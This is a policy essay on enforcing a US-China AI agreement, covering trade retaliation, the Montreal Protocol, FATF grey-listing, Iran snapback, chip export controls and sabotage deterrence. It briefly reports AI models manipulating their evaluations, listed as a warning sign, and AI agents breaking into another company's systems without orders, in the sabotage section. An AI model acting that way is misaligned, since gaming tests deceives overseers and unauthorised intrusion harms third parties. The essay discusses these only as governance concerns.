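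Trade disputes show that measured retaliation can work between equals. In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30 percent on imported steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared duties on $2.2 billion of American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state Bush needed in the next election. He lifted the tariffs in December. The WTO could not have forced him to, because it can only permit other members to retaliate. But the dispute lasted 21 months, much longer than a frontier training run.

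**Loss of market access or supplies** can hurt even a great power quickly. In April 2025, during a tariff war, China began to require licences for exports of several rare earth metals used in motors and electronics. Some carmakers could not replace the metals in time and had to stop production within about two months. The United States then lifted new limits on selling China chip-design software, which China could not quickly replace either, as part of a deal to restore supplies of the metals.

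**Broad sanctions** do more damage than narrow ones, but they change a government's behavior less than their supporters hope. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Russia continued the war. In April the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 percent that year. It shrank by about 1 to 2 percent and grew the next year, helped by oil sales to China and India. Sanctions on China would cost the countries imposing them far more than sanctions on Russia did, because they buy so much from China.

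An AI agreement should not depend on the United States or China accepting a judge's ruling, because both escape rules when the stakes are high enough. Some American critics think enforcement would restrain only the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China takes the benefits of trade agreements and uses its national power to stop others from enforcing them. China has punished countries informally, as when it blocked Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. But it has also obeyed rulings against it, dropping its quotas on rare earth exports in 2015 after losing a WTO case that the United States, the EU and Japan brought in 2012. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

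### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is probably the best example of a treaty that made staying out unattractive. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, because they destroy the ozone layer. The first version required rich members to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required them to phase out CFCs entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries more time.

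The Montreal Protocol banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing refrigerators or air conditioners that contained CFCs from those countries. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explains why countries believed that members would enforce these limits. Without them, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty, where they would have kept damaging the ozone layer while taking business from members. Members therefore gained by enforcing the limits. By contrast, many sanctions also hurt the country imposing them, so it is tempted to lift them.

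Barrett also shows that trade limits can create a tipping point. Suppose, as a simplification, that a country's trade in the affected goods is worth 10 and that giving up CFCs costs 3. Members trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If members make up a share s of the world market, joining is worth 10s − 3 and staying out is worth 10(1 − s), so joining is better once s exceeds 0.65. Below that level, the same rule keeps countries out, because joining would not gain them enough trade to cover the cost of giving up CFCs. To avoid this danger, the negotiators had the protocol take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it.

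Trade limits alone might have looked like bullying to countries that had done little to cause the problem. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund was to have $240 million for its first three years, but $80 million of that depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

CFC producers also had commercial reasons to accept the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would phase them out, and it expected to sell the replacements. American producers had feared that their own government would restrict them while foreign competitors kept making CFCs, so they preferred a rule for everyone. By 2009 every member of the UN had joined the protocol.

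The protocol has held up even when large countries failed to comply. Russia said in 1995 that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals and helped pay for closing its factories, and it stopped production at the end of 2000. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for years, although countries said they no longer produced it. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories, and emissions soon fell. No one had to impose sanctions, probably because the violators were private firms saving money on foam production and Beijing had little to gain by protecting them.

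AI would be harder than ozone because countries would lose more by giving it up. If the cost of joining in the example rises from 3 to 10, the value of all the trade at stake, the tipping point rises from 65 to 100 percent of the world market, which no realistic membership could reach. An AI treaty could lower that cost by leaving most commercial uses alone. It could also offer members access to approved models and the chips to run them, which would partly offset the cost of joining, as the fund and the new refrigerants did for ozone.

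### Grey lists without a treaty

Countries can also put pressure on each other without a treaty. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF publishes standards, and experts from other countries check how well each government meets them. A government with serious gaps goes on a "grey list" if it agrees to fix them, and one that does not cooperate can go on a blacklist, where Iran and North Korea have been for years. FATF's network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026).

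Grey-listing works mainly because foreign banks see a listed country as risky and expensive to deal with and cut back their business there, even though listing does not ban any transaction. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Listed countries often have other troubles that scare off investors, so they used a statistical method that chooses which of many possible influences to control for. They estimated that listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, with foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows such as bank loans each falling by about 3 percent of GDP or slightly more.

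Earlier studies found much smaller effects than Kida and Paetzold did, or none. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) also gives a lower estimate, a fall in inflows of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, that is $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion on Kida and Paetzold's estimate. Even the lower figure would worry a finance minister. Countries that left the list recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. The paper does not claim that listing reduces money laundering, and a government can pass the required laws but enforce them badly.

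*Good Intentions*, from the London defence institute RUSI, criticises FATF for having no legal convention that defines its powers and for appearing to work in private. Poorer countries also carry most of the burden. After one round of listings, 12 of the 21 grey-listed jurisdictions were in sub-Saharan Africa, according to RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*, which recommends that FATF concentrate on countries that matter more to global finance. In February 2026 FATF agreed to give its regional bodies more say.

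FATF's treatment of Russia shows the limits of such pressure. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but has not put it on the grey list or the blacklist. In October 2024 Ukraine proposed blacklisting Russia, but countries including China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa rejected the idea, AML Intelligence (2024) reported, citing Reuters. A year later Russia was still on neither list, while Monaco and Bulgaria were on the grey list, according to Interfax's *FATF leaves Russia's status unchanged* (2025). Kida and Paetzold's estimate does not cover China, which they left out of the sample because of its size and other unusual features.

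### Wagman's proposal for AI

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), who once chaired FATF's risk group, proposes adapting the FATF model to AI. She argues that finance is a better guide than nuclear weapons because private companies build AI on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world. Panels of experts from governments and companies would assess whether each country and developer met agreed criteria. Those that did would gain market access and cooperation, while the others would face rising costs. She considers an understanding between Washington and Beijing essential but not sufficient. She would also bring in a wider group such as the G20.

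Her second article, published on 15 September 2026, deals with the two rivals directly. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, she advises them not to negotiate how fast AI should develop. They would agree in advance on warning signs, and on which development steps each would slow or pause when the signs appeared. Her suggested indicators are:

- fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself;
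- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in computing power that point to aggressive scaling;
- development practices that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

An agreement that restricts development only after a warning sign appears is easier to accept because it requires no sacrifice at signing, but it also postpones the hardest argument until that sign appears. Growth in computing power is the only sign outsiders can observe with any confidence. To check the others, they would need access to the developers. The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as "fast" or "sharp" before a particular company's model was at stake.

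The penalties are a larger difficulty. Grey-listing hurts because the listed country needs foreign banks more than the banks need the country. In AI, the equivalent of the banks would be chip suppliers and cloud companies. Most of them are American, and they are unlikely to stop supplying the United States because a panel told them to. FATF is also slow, and a listed country typically needs two to five years to fix its problems and get off the list, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. Wagman's model therefore looks useful for getting other countries to comply with a deal between Washington and Beijing, but much less useful for holding those two to it.

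### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran knew that Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so they created a procedure, which diplomats called "snapback", for restoring the old UN sanctions without the risk of a veto. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any party to the deal could report a serious violation, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote.

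In August 2020 the United States tried to use the Iran nuclear deal's snapback provision to restore UN sanctions. Thirteen of the 15 Security Council members held that it had lost the right to do so when it left the deal in 2018. Iran was already exceeding the deal's limits by August 2020. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and in July Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors.

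Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the right to do so was due to expire. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes on 26 September, and the sanctions returned the following night. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, despite opposition from two permanent members.

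Iran's currency fell to a record low, but Iran did not return to compliance. It ended an arrangement it had made in September with the inspectors, who still could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. An automatic rule can restore a legal obligation, but each government still decides whether to carry it out. Russia and China declared the return of sanctions invalid, and China had been buying most of Iran's oil despite American sanctions.

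Snapback also protected only one side. When the United States left a deal that Iran was following, Iran had no sanctions to impose and could respond only by breaking the limits. The United States and China would need a rule that worked in both directions. For example, permits to ship chips or run very large data centres could lapse every 90 days unless inspectors from both countries renewed them. A country that cheated would lose its permits without a vote, but a government acting in bad faith could stop the other's shipments by withholding a renewal. To limit this abuse, the permits would need a short grace period and a cap on the number of refusals.

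### Chips as leverage

Few firms can supply frontier AI hardware, so the governments whose laws bind those firms can deny it to other countries. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He concedes that the proposal becomes much less appealing if better algorithms or distributed training make large stocks of chips less important.

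The United States already uses this leverage, mainly to hold China back. Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips were still able to use them remotely in other countries' data centres. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, issued a rule to restrict this. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

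That amount equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A customer below the threshold could still train a 2023-generation model in just over a year. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

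The rule also extends licensing to all advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Exports to about 40 countries already needed such licences, and officials will decide applications for data centres with Chinese customers case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. Smaller states respond to this kind of pressure. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, information that inspectors of an AI agreement would also want.

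The current chip controls on China do little to enforce any agreement. A penalty deters only if the target can avoid it by behaving well, and Chinese companies face these limits whatever Beijing does about AI safety. Suppose that free access to American chips would be worth 10 a year to China and that the controls leave it with 2. If the United States cut off the rest, China would lose 2. If an agreement restored access worth 8, China would lose 8 when that access was cut off. But every chip sold would also give China more hardware to cheat with. Renting out computing power avoids most of that problem, since the chips stay in another country and the operator can cut off the customer within hours. The November rule restricts this kind of supply.

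Using leverage also weakens it. If substitutes replaced a quarter of the remaining dependence each year, a cut-off that did China 10 units of harm at first would do about 4 after three years. Washington's controls are only one reason for China's effort to build its own chips, which began well before 2022, but they have guaranteed Chinese companies a home market for those chips. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese models have made major advances despite the restrictions. Closing the American market to those models would hurt American companies too. MacCarthy's *How the US and China Can Step Back* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for over a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

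The controls also make talks harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American pressure on Chinese AI disrupts progress towards any global safety framework. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent could therefore use the AI dialogue to offer relief from the controls in return for limits on AI, though Chinese officials may conclude he is only buying time.

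Supporters of the controls would answer that no agreement exists to enforce, and that a shortage of chips restrains China without any promise from Beijing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify". If he is right about verification, giving up the controls for a promise would be a bad trade. The controls are compatible in principle with an agreement, as long as Washington is willing to relax them to get one.

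### Countries outside the deal

A limit that bound only the United States and China would give every other country a reason to attract their developers. An American company could move a training run to the Gulf, or a Chinese one could use a partner in South-East Asia. Each government could apply its limits to its own companies wherever they operate, but not to a foreign company that hired their staff, so the two governments would also have to control what others can buy.

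The United States has begun to organise the suppliers. Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure technology supply chains, began in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In November 2026, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration, VOA reports. Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined the first five. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, are not among them. A day after the announcement, Washington singled out several countries for a high risk of smuggling, including Singapore, which had signed.

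A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, asked about the Pax Silica declaration, said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Pax Silica could help to enforce an agreement that China had joined, because its members could refuse chips to any country outside the agreement. In its present form, it gives China a reason to supply those countries itself. Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, but a government with no other source would buy them. The United States and China can deny chips to the rest of the world only if they act together. Most of the market would then be inside the agreement, as it was for the founders of the Montreal Protocol.

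Other countries might resent such a cartel. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. Suppliers tightened their exports after India's first test in 1974, but in 2008 they exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted India as a partner. The United States or China could want a similar exception for a friendly country's data centres, and each exception would weaken the rule for everyone else.

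### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who has since moved to Meta, proposed a way to restrain AI without an agreement in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI would threaten its rivals' survival whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the expectation of sabotage would deter the state from starting.

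The paper describes an escalation from spying to covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally to physical attack. It argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position, since data centres are fragile and hard to hide. It recommends that governments make the position more stable by stating their intentions clearly, building data centres away from cities and agreeing to some inspection.

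The threat's power to deter depends on how often rivals would detect and stop a bid for dominance. Suppose that a successful bid is worth 10 to a government, a failed one is worth −5, and restraint is worth 3. If rivals notice 70 percent of bids and can stop 60 percent of those, they stop 42 percent. A bid is then worth 0.58 × 10 − 0.42 × 5 = 3.7, which is more than restraint, so the government goes ahead. If they notice 90 percent and can stop 80 percent of those, a bid is worth −0.8, and restraint is the better choice. A policy meant for a world without agreements therefore needs detection nearly as good as an agreement does, but with less help from the other side.

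Critics point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually and no single step marks a bid for dominance. Supporters reply that deterrence has always involved unclear lines, and that states could draw one at AI systems that carry out AI research without people. But to enforce that line, a rival would have to detect such research inside a company.

Sabotage may also only delay a rival's programme. Stuxnet, a cyberattack widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran later had many more. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger secret programme. An AI developer can limit the damage from sabotage by keeping copies of a model's weights in several places. Supporters of sabotage answer that a delay is enough if rivals can repeat the attack or use the time to negotiate.

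The danger of escalation is harder to answer. A government with nuclear weapons might treat an attack on its largest data centres as the start of a war. Covert sabotage is less provocative, but the target may not recognise it as a warning. The target may also suspect sabotage where none occurred, since training runs fail for ordinary reasons and AI agents can break into systems without orders, as OpenAI's agents did to another company in July 2026. The threat of attack or sabotage also gives each side a reason to hide its most advanced work and protect it better, which makes inspection harder. Inspectors knew less about Iran's uranium after the strikes of June 2025 than they did before.

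The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a more general argument against relying on deterrence. If the first state to build AGI wins everything, each state would rather launch an unsafe system than let its rival go first. This is a strong objection to deterrence by keeping pace, in which each side only builds more. Sabotage is meant to stop a state before it wins, so the objection applies to sabotage only if a state believes it can finish building AGI undetected or faster than its rivals can respond, which would give it a strong reason to hurry.

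The threat of sabotage is more believable against a smaller country and less likely to start a major war. It may already make the United States and China more cautious, but neither could safely use it to punish an ordinary violation. For example, a late declaration of 500 chips would not justify an attack on a power station.

### When high compliance means little

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states usually keep their agreements, and that help works better than penalties when they do not. They attributed most violations to vague texts or a lack of money and skill. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They did not dispute that compliance was high, but argued that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they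 would have done anyway, so a good record is weak evidence of how they would behave under a demanding treaty.

Downs and his colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger gains but also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger penalties. Their measure is hard to apply because no one can observe what a government would have done without the agreement. The Montreal Protocol also shows that a deep agreement can have high compliance, though trade limits and funding supported it.

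If two rival governments capped training runs at 10^28 FLOP while no developer could afford a run that large, both would comply perfectly for some time. Neither would learn whether the other would obey a cap that stopped it from training its best model. A shallow agreement like this can still be worth signing, because officials learn to work together and inspectors can practise, but it would be a mistake to treat compliance with it as evidence that either government would comply with a deeper one.

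To test whether an agreement is enforceable, a negotiator can take the most tempting violation and compare the violator's gain with its expected loss. If cheating gains 5 units and the other side has a 65 percent chance of detecting it, the penalty has to be at least 7.7 units. The negotiator then has to check that the injured side would really impose it. If cutting off chips would hurt Washington more than ignoring the violation, Beijing will expect to get away with it. Finally, the penalty has to arrive before the violator has secured its gain, and it has to end when the violator returns to compliance, or the violator will have nothing to gain by stopping.

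Any agreement that a state could otherwise gain by breaking seems to need a credible penalty. Between the United States and China, the penalties will mostly be suspending the agreement and cutting off supplies, which work only while neither country has a decisive lead. Sanctions and outside pressure help mainly to keep third countries in the agreement. An agreement is in trouble if nobody would dare to use its only penalty, if each violation leads to a quarrel about whether to respond, or if one side has already imposed every penalty it has and so has nothing left to threaten.
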